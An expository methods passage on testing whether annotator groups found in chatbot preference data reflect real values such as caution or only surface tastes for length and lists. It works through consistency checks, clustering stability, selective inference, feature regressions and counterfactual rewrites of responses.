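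A person with a real preference won't always repeat a choice. If someone picks the cautious response with 80% probability each time, two independent choices on the same pair match 68% of the time, and with 75% probability they match about 63% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a preference of this strength can be worth learning.

This makes 10 repeats too few to judge individuals. A person who guesses gives the same answer both times on seven or more of the 10 pairs about 17% of the time. A person who picks their preferred answer 80% of the time on every pair matches on five or fewer about 19% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats to estimate one person's consistency.

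Groups are easier to judge than individuals because their members' repeats can be combined. The 140 members of B answered 1,400 repeated pairs, enough to estimate their match rate to within a few percentage points. If B's rate is close to 50% and A's is 68%, the algorithm has probably put the people who were guessing into B.

Such a group could still appear to prefer long answers. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on data with a random share of the choices reversed. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with no reversals to 0.29 with 30% reversed. A reward model fitted to careless annotators might therefore favor length more than the annotators do. It's safer to measure B's preference for length directly from its choices.

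### What choice blindness does and does not imply

Wu also ran an experiment on choice blindness, in which people don't notice that the option they chose has been swapped for one they rejected. In a well-known earlier experiment, people picked which of two faces they found more attractive, and most did not notice when researchers handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice.

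Wu adapted this to AI annotation. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After some choices, a new page showed the selected response and asked for a reason. On four trials per person, the page showed the rejected response instead. Participants failed to report the switch on 91% of the 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 never reported one. One participant chose an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then showed the other answer, which confused Venus with Lucifer, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

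However, the design made the switch hard to notice. The second page showed only one response, without an A or B label, so participants could not compare it with the other. The texts were unfamiliar and were about things the participants had little reason to remember. Some of the written reasons fitted the original choice better than the response on the page, and 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the switching, often only in a questionnaire at the end.

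More importantly, the 91% figure is not an estimate of how many preference labels are wrong, because Wu never asked anyone to make the same choice again. Someone can steadily prefer cautious answers and still forget which of two texts they picked a moment ago. Wu argues that undetected switches corrupt the training signal, but in ordinary annotation the software records the original choice and nobody switches it.

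The experiment does give a reason to distrust people's explanations of their choices. If people can fluently defend a choice they did not make, a developer can't learn why B's members prefer cautious answers just by asking them. It also suggests that annotators shouldn't see their first answer when they judge a repeated pair, because they may defend it.

### Running the grouping again

If B's members do repeat their choices more often than chance, the next step is to test whether the algorithm would find B again after an irrelevant change.

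The easiest check is to rerun EM from different random reward models. EM can settle on a solution that no small change improves, even when a much better one exists. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) uses the term "jumping" for when different starts lead to different solutions of this kind. If 50 starts give several quite different groupings that fit nearly equally well, the developer has no good reason to prefer the one that contains B.

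A second check is to draw bootstrap samples. The developer picks 400 annotators at random from the original 400, with replacement, so some appear more than once and a sample contains about 253 different people on average. The developer should resample whole annotators rather than individual choices, because choices made by the same person are not independent. The developer then reruns the algorithm on the sample, assigns all the original annotators to the new reward models, and compares the result with the original groups. If B disappears from many samples, it may depend on a few unusual people. *Resampling Method For Unsupervised Estimation Of Cluster Validity* is an early proposal to judge groups by their stability under resampling.

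Both checks reuse the same choices, so they can miss a pattern that arose by chance in those choices. For a more demanding check, the developer divides the prompts into two random halves, infers groups separately from each, and compares the results. Every annotator appears in both halves, with about 30 judgments in each. All pairs from one prompt, including repeats, must stay in the same half, or the halves will agree partly because they share material.

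Suppose the two halves give this result:

| | A in second half | B in second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in first half** | 220 | 40 | 260 |
| **B in first half** | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| **Total** | 260 | 140 | 400 |

The halves agree on 320 of the 400 annotators, or 80%. That sounds high, but two unrelated groupings of these sizes would agree fairly often too. Both would put someone in A with probability 0.65 × 0.65 and in B with probability 0.35 × 0.35, which gives 54.5% in total. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the groupings achieve:

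kappa = (0.80 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.56

Kappa requires the developer to decide which group in the second half corresponds to B, because the algorithm's group names are arbitrary. The adjusted Rand index avoids this by looking at pairs of annotators. The 400 people form 79,800 pairs. For 54,200 of them, or 67.9%, the two halves agree about whether the two people belong together. Groupings of these sizes would agree on 50.4% of pairs by chance, so

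adjusted Rand index = (0.679 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) = 0.35

An index of 0.35 is clearly above the value of about 0 we would expect if all 400 annotators had the same preferences, but there is no general threshold for a high enough index. If two real groups exist and the errors in the two halves are independent, misassigning about 11% of the annotators in each half would be enough to make 20% of them switch groups. Using all 60 judgments would reduce that error.

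### Why an algorithm returns groups that do not exist

The same table can arise when there are no groups. Suppose the rates at which annotators pick the cautious response follow a bell curve centered on 50%, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. If we call the most cautious 35% "group B" in each half of the prompts, the adjusted Rand index will again be about 0.35. About 20% of the annotators will switch groups even though they are consistent, because the line between A and B is arbitrary.

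EM returns K groups because it has no step that tests whether one population would describe the data just as well. When Kim and colleagues split their simulated robot users into two, three and five groups, the average separation scores were 0.64, 0.61 and 0.54. These scores fall gradually and aren't strong evidence for any one K.

Better prediction also does not show that annotators fall into distinct groups. If annotators vary along a bell curve, splitting them into two groups with different averages can capture 64% of the variance. The best three groups capture 81%, and the best four capture 88%. With enough data, each additional group can improve predictions of new choices even though no number of groups is correct. When the groups are latent classes (hidden categories that a model infers from people's answers), statisticians call this over-extraction. The model uses several categories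 to approximate a continuous difference or an oddly shaped distribution.

Some researchers choose K by looking for the most stable grouping. Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, calls this method popular and reviews the theory behind it. But a stable K can be wrong. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* gives an example with one cluster on the left and two on the right. With K = 2, standard k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest group average, always separates the left cluster from the other two, so the result is perfectly stable even though there are three clusters.

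This could easily happen to group B. The population might contain one set of people who value caution, another who like lists, and a larger set who want short, direct answers. With K = 2, the algorithm might combine the first two sets every time. The developer should try K = 3 and K = 4 and check whether B stays whole, splits into recognizable groups, or splits differently on each run.

Simulation gives a more direct test for groups that the algorithm creates itself:

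1. Fit a model in which all annotators belong to one population but vary continuously in their preferences for features such as caution and length.
2. Use it to simulate choices for the same number of annotators, giving each one the same pairs that the real annotator saw.
3. Run the original grouping algorithm on the simulated choices, with the same K and the same number of random starts.
4. Record how well the groups separate, how much they improve predictions of new choices, and how closely the prompt halves agree.
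5. Repeat this a few hundred times and compare the results with those from the real data.

Step 1 needs to allow continuous variation, because if the simulated annotators are all identical, almost any lasting difference between real people will make the real groups look impressive. In the bell-curve example, the real index of 0.35 would easily beat simulations with identical annotators but would be typical of those with continuous variation.

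If the real groups don't stand out from the second kind of simulation, the annotators may still differ in their values, but along a continuous range of how much caution they want. The developer should then describe B as the more cautious end of that range. In methods such as max-min training, moving the cutoff changes who belongs to B and therefore what B's reward model favors.

### Testing a split on the data that made it

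An ordinary significance test of whether A and B differ in how often they choose cautious answers can't replace these checks. The test will almost always find a difference, because the algorithm formed the groups to be different.

In the earlier example of 400 identical annotators, the upper and lower halves differ by about 10 percentage points in how often they happened to pick the longer answer. Each half contains 12,000 choices, so an ordinary test gives the difference a standard error of about 0.65 points. That puts it more than 15 standard errors from zero, although the annotators have identical preferences.

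In *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, Chen and Gao (2026) measured how serious this problem is. In one illustration, they simulated two true groups and told k-means to find three, so it had to split a true group. Across their simulations, an ordinary test wrongly found a difference between groups with the same true average in 85–100% of runs. At the usual 5% level, this should happen in 5% of runs.

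Setting aside some of the people for the test does not solve the problem of false positives. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, tried this on simulated data with no groups. They found clusters in one set of observations, assigned the remaining observations to those clusters, and tested whether the remaining observations differed between clusters. The test still produced far too many false positives, because the values used to assign the remaining observations to clusters were the same values that the test compared.

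Selective inference corrects the test by accounting for the grouping step. Gao and colleagues compare the difference between two clusters with how large it would usually be among datasets where the algorithm returns those same clusters. They imagine moving the two clusters closer together or further apart, and work out at which distances the algorithm would still find them. In one example, the averages are 4 units apart, and the algorithm would return the same clusters at any distance of at least 2.8. The test therefore compares 4 only with distances of at least 2.8, because smaller ones would never have led to this test.

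*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extends the approach to k-means. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) adapts it to one feature at a time, which would suit a developer who wants to know whether A and B differ in caution specifically. The earlier tests require the developer to know or estimate how the measurements vary together. Chen and Gao remove that requirement, and their general test works with any clustering algorithm. But it assumes that the measurements follow bell curves, so it would suit summaries of each annotator's preferences better than individual choices.

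Preference data also offer a simpler solution, because each annotator makes many choices. The developer can form the groups using half of the prompts and test the difference on the other half. Nobody's group then depends on the choices used in the test, as it did in the failed attempt to set people aside.

This also gives a more accurate estimate of the difference's size. In the bell-curve example, people in B would choose the cautious response about 30 percentage points more often than people in A on the half used to form the groups, but only about 23 points more often on the other half, because some people landed in B partly by chance. A significant result on the second half shows that people in B are more cautious on average, but not whether A and B are distinct groups or two parts of one range.

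### Testing the groups on new topics

Random prompt halves contain roughly the same mix of topics, so if B's members prefer caution only on medical questions, B will still appear in both halves. To see whether the preference is broader, the developer has to form the groups using some topics, such as medicine, and test them on others, such as law and finance. As before, the new pairs must contain responses that differ in caution.

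In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) tested whether differences between people recur across prompts. Twenty people each judged the same 600 pairs of AI-generated app screens, and on average two people agreed on 62% of the pairs. Thirteen of them then explained their choices on the 106 most contested pairs. The researchers coded these explanations for four considerations, such as whether someone emphasized readability or visual polish.

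They then divided the prompts at random 500 times and compared each person's scores in the two halves. The median correlations were:

| Consideration | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|
| Readability or visual polish | 0.92 |
| Simple or complete interface | 0.84 |
| Use of images | 0.68 |
| Light or dark colors | 0.53 |

The first two correlations are high, but they describe what people wrote, and at most 13 people contributed to each. Someone who habitually writes about readability would score consistently even if readability had little influence on their choices. Wu's experiment is another reason to be careful with such explanations. When participants explained their earlier choices, they kept 92.7% of them, but they could see those choices, so this was not an independent retest. The splits were random, so they tested new prompts without deliberately holding out whole types of screen.

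The evidence from choices is weaker. Peng and colleagues predicted each person's choices on new screens from the other 19 people's judgments. Their method was right 61.1% of the time without any information about the person, and 62.1% of the time after learning from eight of that person's choices. This small gain shows that consistent explanations need not lead to much better predictions. It doesn't show that individual preferences fail to carry over, because eight choices may be too few to reveal much about someone.

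If B does not carry over to new topics, its members may still have a value in common. Someone can reasonably think that chatbots should be cautious about medicine and relaxed about recipes. In that case the developer has evidence only for a medical preference and shouldn't use B's reward model to decide how the chatbot answers everything else. The members may also be interpreting the instructions differently on different topics. This is a problem of measurement invariance, and repeating questions can't resolve it.

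None of these checks can distinguish a value from a consistent preference for long answers. A group of people who prefer long answers can reappear with new random starts, bootstrap samples and new prompts, and across topics such as medicine, law and travel. It may even look more stable than a group that values caution, because nearly every pair of responses differs in length, while far fewer differ in caution.

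## Measuring how much of the split surface features explain

If group B passes these checks, the developer needs to know how much length, lists and other surface features explain its members' choices. It helps to know first how often annotators disagree about these features.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined this in two public datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs, each judged by four people. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, and three to five people scored both responses in each pair from 1 to 5. The researchers selected the pairs on which annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out those where everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference. These disagreements made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

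They then read 100 of these pairs from each dataset and drew up ten causes of disagreement:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows two valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model says it is unable | 4% | 4% |
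| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors and made-up facts | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over one pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%. Verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets, so even before looking at B's choices, a developer should consider a taste for long or formatted answers a likely explanation. This starting estimate should depend on the dataset. Safety refusals caused none of the disagreements in HelpSteer2, so a group found there would be unlikely to reflect a difference over safety.

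These percentages are rough. Three of the researchers separately coded 50 more pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately (Cohen's kappa just under 0.6). With 50 to 100 pairs, a figure near 40% has a margin of error of 10 to 14 points.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than errors. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes by reading the responses. No annotator judged the same pair twice, so some of the disagreement over length may not reflect stable preferences.

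### Comparing the groups feature by feature

To find out what separates A from B, the developer first measures how the two responses in each pair differ. The difference in length should be measured relative to how long the responses are. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, analyzes votes from a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. It divides the difference in length by the total length of both responses, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens (word fragments) differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. It also counts headers, bold text and lists.

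Labeling tone, hedging and refusal requires judgment, so researchers usually have a language model do it. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues had a Gemini model sort each chatbot's tone into one of five classes, from very negative to very positive, and told it to ignore what the user had written. A developer should check a sample of such labels by hand.

A yes-or-no label for refusal is probably too coarse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had language models judge pairs in which both responses refused. Refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time against refusals that didn't, while those that flatly stated an inability to comply won 22%. Annotators may also care about such differences.

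The developer then fits a logistic regression within each group:

log-odds(first response chosen) = b₀ + b₁ × (difference in length) + b₂ × (difference in lists) + …

The constant b₀ accounts for any tendency to pick whichever response comes first. Each of the other coefficients is a slope that measures how strongly the group's choices depend on one feature when the others are equal. Scaling every feature to a standard deviation of 1 makes the slopes comparable. As before, the developer should form the groups on half of the prompts and estimate the slopes on the other half.

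Suppose this gives the following invented results:

| Feature | Slope in A | Slope in B | Difference | 99% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.22 to 0.48 |
| Lists | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.42 to 0.68 |
| Hedging and warnings | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.27 to 0.53 |
| Refusal | −0.50 | −0.40 | 0.10 | −0.05 to 0.25 |
| Positive tone | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.08 to 0.18 |

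Group B's members like lists much more than group A's members do. When responses are equal in length and use of lists, B's members like warnings and A's members dislike them. Neither group likes refusals, and the data don't show whether one group dislikes them more.

The intervals are 99% rather than 95% because the table contains five tests. If A and B did not differ on any of five independent features, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 23%. With 32 features it would be 81%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives 1% here.

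As in the earlier stability check, the developer should calculate these intervals by resampling whole annotators, because this can change the result. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people compared stories written by different models. When the researchers resampled only the story pairs, 10 of 18 comparisons looked significant. In one, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o in at least 99.9% of the resamples, but that preference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for differences between annotators.

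They allowed for annotators' individual tendencies with a mixed-effects model, which assumes that these tendencies follow a bell curve and estimates its width. The model can include a separate baseline for each annotator, a separate slope for each feature, or both. Statisticians don't agree on a rule for choosing among these. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) starts with as many terms that vary by annotator as the data can support, then removes those that make the fit unstable or add too little.

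The choice can change the conclusion. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalyzed a dataset of offensiveness ratings for Reddit comments. Earlier researchers had found that annotators' personal characteristics predicted their ratings. In the new analysis, no characteristic predicted ratings by itself, which Maurer and colleagues suggest may be because they gave each annotator a separate baseline.

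### Why the features need testing together

Surface features tend to occur together. Refusals, for instance, are usually short. The longest of the 998 language model refusals examined in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) had 95 words. Length also depends on the kind of refusal. In the training data for *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a bare statement of refusal averaged 89 characters, while a refusal with its reasons averaged 457.

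Refusals tend to be short, so a developer who tests refusal alone will mistake annotators who like long answers for annotators who dislike refusals. Testing length alone leads to the reverse mistake. A joint regression separates the two preferences by using the pairs in which a refusal was long or a compliant answer was short.

In a regression on Chatbot Arena votes that controlled for length and formatting, Chen, Chiang and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 0.015 for a positive tone and 0.029 for a very positive one. Without those controls, the coefficients were 0.026 and 0.042, so part of the apparent preference for a positive tone was a preference for longer, more formatted answers.

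Testing correlated features jointly makes the estimate of each one's effect less precise. If two features have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of each slope is about 1.7 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. With a correlation near 1, the data contain almost no pairs that could separate their effects.

Adding every possible feature makes this worse. Maurer and colleagues started with 327 linguistic features. They kept those whose correlation with every other feature was below 0.5, sorted the rest into clusters of similar features, and kept one from each cluster. They then used a statistical method that pulls small, uncertain effects toward zero. Their data were ratings of single texts for harmful language, but the same procedure would work for preference pairs.

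Deciding which features to treat as spurious is harder. Hedging and refusal are surface features, but if B believes chatbots should be more careful, B would also show that belief by choosing responses that hedge or refuse. A regression that includes both features might fully explain B's choices, but that wouldn't show that B has no distinctive values. If a developer wants to know whether B cares about caution, the rival explanations are length, formatting and tone, while hedging and refusal are ways of expressing that value.

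### Finding features without a list

All of this assumes that the developer has thought of the right features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat platform that showed users two responses side by side and asked which they preferred. Users favored longer and more formatted responses, as expected, but they also favored responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, though an unmeasured factor might explain the pattern.

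The developer should add source model and loading time to the regression wherever the records allow. A list of text features can miss the source model, which mattered most when Verhoeven and colleagues analyzed PRISM. Few people would list loading time as a surface feature, and no analysis of the text alone could find it.

For features of the text, the developer can use *What's In My Human Feedback?* (WIMHF), the method with which Movva and colleagues compared PRISM and Community Alignment. It needs no list and works as follows:

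1. **Turn each response into numbers.** An embedding model converts a response into 1,536 numbers that capture much of its meaning. Subtracting one response's numbers from the other's gives a numerical description of how they differ.
2. **Find recurring differences.** A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which only about four are active for any one pair. Because so few are active, each feature has to stand for a common kind of difference. Its sign indicates which response has more of it.
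3. **Describe each feature.** A language model reads five pairs in which the feature is especially strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". It does this five times with different examples.
4. **Test the descriptions.** A second language model reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits the description better. The correlation between these marks and the feature's values is the description's fidelity. Movva and colleagues keep the best of the five descriptions and discard the feature if even that correlation is not significant after a Bonferroni correction.
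5. **Relate the features to choices.** A logistic regression estimates how each feature affects the chance of being chosen, with the difference in word count as a control.

The first four steps don't use anyone's choices, so a developer can run them on candidate responses before paying for annotation, and B's members can't influence which features emerge.

Movva and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets. On average, the features captured about two thirds of a fine-tuned reward model's advantage over guessing. The figure was 93% for Chatbot Arena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, so the features leave out much of what drives choices in some datasets. Some Community Alignment annotators had explained their choices in writing. In 60% of 5,000 cases, the explanation mentioned at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive ones.

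Movva and colleagues also compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method in which a language model reads preference pairs and proposes principles that might explain them. They took each method's top 10 features for each of five datasets and put both sets into one regression. Of WIMHF's 50 features, 34 were significant, as were 21 of the other method's. Each method's features captured something the other's missed, so a developer shouldn't treat either list as complete.

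The descriptions also need careful interpretation. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that the responses mostly brought up sustainability where nobody had asked about it. One user wanted outfit ideas for a formal event and got advice about renting clothes to avoid waste. The annotators may only have wanted answers to their questions, rather than objecting to sustainability itself. The autoencoder can't distinguish these explanations because it compares the responses without seeing the prompt.

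If a feature described as "adds warnings" separates A from B, the developer should likewise read the pairs behind it before concluding anything about caution. Movva and colleagues note that their features predict choices but may not cause them.

### Which features annotators differ on

A feature can have a large average effect without dividing annotators. To find the divisive features, Movva and colleagues ran a separate regression for each annotator in Community Alignment, estimating annotator-specific slopes. They then combined the results, assuming that the true slopes follow a bell curve. This step removes the variation that arises only because each annotator made a limited number of choices. The remaining standard deviation measures how much annotators really differ.

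| Feature | Average slope | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 |
| Prose instead of an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 |
| Concrete suggestions instead of ethical or social critique | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections | −0.26 | 0.21 |
| Avoids the subject of food | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Annotators disagree far more about prose versus lists than about anything else. Most prefer lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% prefer prose. No algorithm identified these 18% as a group. The estimate looks like the tail of one continuous distribution, since a normal distribution with a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42 has about 19% of its area above zero. A clustering algorithm set to find two groups (K = 2) could still split this distribution and return a "prose group".

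Even in Community Alignment, where style varies little, formatting was the most divisive feature. A developer who finds two groups in ordinary chatbot data should first check whether they differ over formatting. Three of the next four features relate to values, but with about half the spread of formatting. Real differences over values could exist in the same data and be harder for a grouping algorithm to detect.

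As a check, Movva and colleagues randomly divided the annotators into two halves and estimated the spreads again in each. They used 31 features and only annotators with at least 200 judgments. The ranking of features by divisiveness was similar in both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.77. This supports the claim that some features divide people more than others. It doesn't test whether the same person keeps the same slope on new prompts, which would require dividing each annotator's prompts instead.

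In the running example, each annotator made only 60 choices, so an individual slope has a standard error of at least 0.26. For a feature that divides people as much as the choice between prose and lists does, about 73% of the variation in the estimated slopes would be real. For a feature with a spread of 0.22, only 42% would be. The developer can therefore learn something about an individual's taste for lists but much less about their interest in sustainability. The group regressions combine annotators, which makes the weaker differences easier to measure.

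### Dividing up the gain in prediction

The regressions show only how A and B differ. To measure how much of the benefit of splitting the annotators comes from surface features, the developer can compare how well four models predict the same held-out choices.

The measure is log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator actually made. Lower is better, and a model that always says 50% scores 0.693. In the running example, the developer holds out a third of the prompts, forms the groups using only the rest, and gets these results:

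| Model | Held-out log loss | Gain over one model |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 0.660 | – |
| A separate reward model for each group | 0.630 | 0.030 |
| One reward model plus annotator-specific slopes for surface features | 0.636 | 0.024 |
| Both groups and slopes | 0.628 | 0.032 |

The surface features here are length, formatting and tone. Hedging and refusal are left to the groups' reward models, for the reason given above.

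The two separate gains add up to 0.054, but using both together gains only 0.032. Groups and slopes must therefore be predicting many of the same choices. We can divide the 0.032 into parts:

- **Unique to groups:** 0.636 − 0.628 = 0.008, the improvement from adding groups to a model that already has the slopes
- **Unique to surface features:** 0.630 − 0.628 = 0.002, the improvement from adding slopes to a model that already has the groups
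- **Shared:** 0.032 − 0.008 − 0.002 = 0.022, which either one provides without the other

The 0.008 means the groups carry information about new choices that the measured surface features lack. A difference over caution could explain it, but so could a surface feature the developer missed or a poor measurement of tone. It could also arise if B's members like lists only for practical questions, which a single slope per person can't represent.

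An annotator's slopes are noisy because they come from about 40 choices, while a group's reward model pools thousands. Membership in B might therefore be a better estimate of someone's taste for lists than that person's own record. The developer can check this by fitting another model in which each annotator's slopes start from the group's average. If the 0.008 disappears, B was only helping to measure surface tastes.

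The 0.002 means that once we know someone's group, their personal taste in length and formatting adds almost nothing. We would see this if B were purely a group of people who like lists, or if everyone who valued caution happened to like lists equally, so it isn't evidence against B.

Most of the gain is in the shared 0.022, which the developer can't divide further with these data. B's members may like lists and end up with warnings because the two tend to appear together, or the reverse may be true. The share attributed to surface features therefore depends on which model the developer fits first. If the slopes are fitted first, surface features account for 0.024 of the 0.032, or 75%, but if the groups are fitted first, they add only 0.002, or 6%. The developer should publish both figures, because the data don't support choosing one over the other.

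With 20 held-out choices from each of the 400 annotators, the standard error is roughly 0.0014 for the 0.008 and 0.0007 for the 0.002. Resampling annotators would give larger standard errors, and the 0.002 might then be indistinguishable from zero. The shared part can also be negative. If the people who wanted caution disliked length, each preference could mask the other's effect, and the two together would improve prediction by more than the sum of their separate gains.

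A small unique part for groups doesn't prove that values play a small role, because the reward models may have failed to learn those values. When Verhoeven and colleagues tested reward models on unseen pairs, the models tended to favor longer answers and answers that complied with the request, even where annotators had chosen otherwise. A model of B trained on 140 people could rely on length in the same way and miss much of what those people think about caution.

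### Why a correlation with length is not enough

A test that calls group B spurious if its members choose longer answers would reject many real value differences, although it would be much simpler.

Suppose B's members care only about hedging, and one standard deviation more of it raises their log-odds of choosing a response by 0.4. If hedging and length have a correlation of 0.5, a regression on length alone will give B a slope of about 0.2. With 140 people making 60 choices each, that slope would be highly significant, although nobody in B cares about length.

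Longer outputs can also be better. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had people compare outputs constructed to differ in quality, and the better ones were usually longer. Under one assumption, about 66% of the annotators' above-chance preference for the better outputs was associated with length. The paper warns against reading this as length bias, since people may have chosen the longer outputs because they were better. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang make the same point about their own controls. A worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and more useful, so controlling for length may remove some of the credit the answer deserves.

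Whether to control for length depends on the purpose. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) adjusts an automated ranking of chatbots and treats length as an undesirable mediator, meaning that a chatbot affects the verdict through the length of its answers but shouldn't. This makes sense for a ranking, because developers could otherwise improve a chatbot's position by padding its answers. It is less clear whether the same adjustment makes sense for B. Warnings make answers longer, so removing every effect that works through length would also remove part of the effect of caution.

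For the same reason, the developer can't attribute the shared 0.022 to lists just because lists are easier to measure. To divide it, the developer still needs pairs in which caution varies independently of length and format.

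## Testing surface features by editing the responses

To get such pairs, the developer can rewrite a response to change one feature, for example by turning a list into prose, while keeping everything else as close to the original as possible. The two versions form a counterfactual pair. If B's members choose the list version more often than A's members do, the reason must be the format or something else the rewriting changed.

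### Why regression can't settle the question

Longer answers on a French website for comparing chatbots tend to have more lists and bold text, according to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026). A regression can adjust for these features once researchers have counted them, but not for something nobody measured, such as how well the longer answer explained its reasoning.

*JudgmentBench* shows how misleading observed choices can be. Practicing lawyers compared legal documents written by a Claude model, and the better document was the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. The size of the gap in length didn't seem to matter, since the lawyers chose the better document 64% of the time when the gap was smallest and 66% when it was largest.

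The researchers then had the model rewrite the weaker document so that it was longer than the better one by about as much as it had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of their earlier comparisons again, using the new versions. The better document's win rate in these comparisons fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The 95% interval for this drop is wide, at 11 to 41 percentage points, but reversing the lengths clearly changed the lawyers' choices.

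The longer versions may also have been more useful, so to test length itself, the developer has to add words without adding anything useful.

### People and reward models can react differently

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used counterfactual pairs to test five features:

- **length**
- **structure**, meaning lists instead of prose
- **jargon**
- **sycophancy**, meaning excessive agreement with the user
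- **vagueness**, meaning many general claims instead of a few specific ones

For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to increase the feature, and rewrote the result to remove it again. These two rewrites formed a pair. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. Paid online participants judged the pairs for most features, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those questions required expertise. Four reward models scored the same pairs.

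Models favored the version with more of the feature in over 60% of pairs, a share that Bharadwaj and colleagues call "skew". The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs, which the paper calls "miscalibration".

The gap between reward models and people varied by feature. The reward models favored the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people did so in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. But both favored lists in about 90% of pairs.

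Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly the amount of each feature correlated with choices. The average correlation was −0.12 for people, indicating a slight dislike of the features, and +0.36 for a strong reward model, which tended to favor them.

With about 90 usable pairs per feature, the human percentages for length and jargon have margins of error of 8 to 10 points. The paper scores agreement as 1 when all three judges agree and ⅔ when they split two to one. Average agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, but judges choosing at random would average 75%. Some of the miscalibration for these features therefore probably comes from unreliable human majorities. The gap in skew for length is harder to explain this way, because random choices would move the human figure toward 50%, and it was 34%.

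The exaggeration may come from the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. In the edited pairs, different people chose the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time. One plausible reason for the difference is that jargon often appears in knowledgeable answers in ordinary data. A reward model trained on those data can learn to reward the jargon itself.

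The same could happen with group B. Suppose its reward model gives the longer version of an answer a higher score in 80% of pairs, but B's members choose that version only 53% of the time. The model gives too much weight to length, which the members barely care about. A developer who tested only the model would wrongly conclude that B's members like long answers.

Reward models can score thousands of pairs with little effort, while people have to read each one. A reasonable compromise is to use the models to find features that might separate A from B, then test those features on people. The developer should test caution on people regardless of the models' results, because B's reward model may not have learned it.

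Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models by training them on extra pairs, each of which ranked the response annotators had originally chosen above a version of the rejected response with more of the unwanted feature. This reduced the average gap between the models' skew and people's from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and reduced miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%. But miscalibration rose slightly for lists and sycophancy, which the models had not favored more than people did. Those increases were within the margin of error, but they illustrate how a developer who trained B's reward model this way without first testing B's members could remove a preference that the members actually have.

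### Crossing content with format

To find out whether B responds to caution or to lists, the developer can vary both. For a question such as "Can I run on a sore knee?", they write a cautious answer that advises resting and seeing a doctor, and a permissive one that says running is fine if the pain is mild. They write each answer as a list and as prose, keeping the lengths similar.

In half of the comparisons, the cautious answer is a list and the permissive one is prose, and in the other half the formats are reversed. For example, the developer could prepare 40 questions and have each annotator judge every question once, with 20 in each arrangement.

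Two possible results for B, with one for A as a comparison, might look like this:

| Group | Chooses caution when it is the list | Chooses caution when it is the prose | Content effect | Format effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, if content matters most | 68% | 64% | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| B, if format matters most | 70% | 34% | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| A | 52% | 48% | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The second column distinguishes the explanations. The first is almost no use on its own, because B chooses the cautious list about as often in both cases.

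To calculate the effects, let c be the effect of caution on the log-odds of choosing an answer, and f the effect of being the list rather than the prose. Then

log-odds of choosing caution when it is the list = c + f

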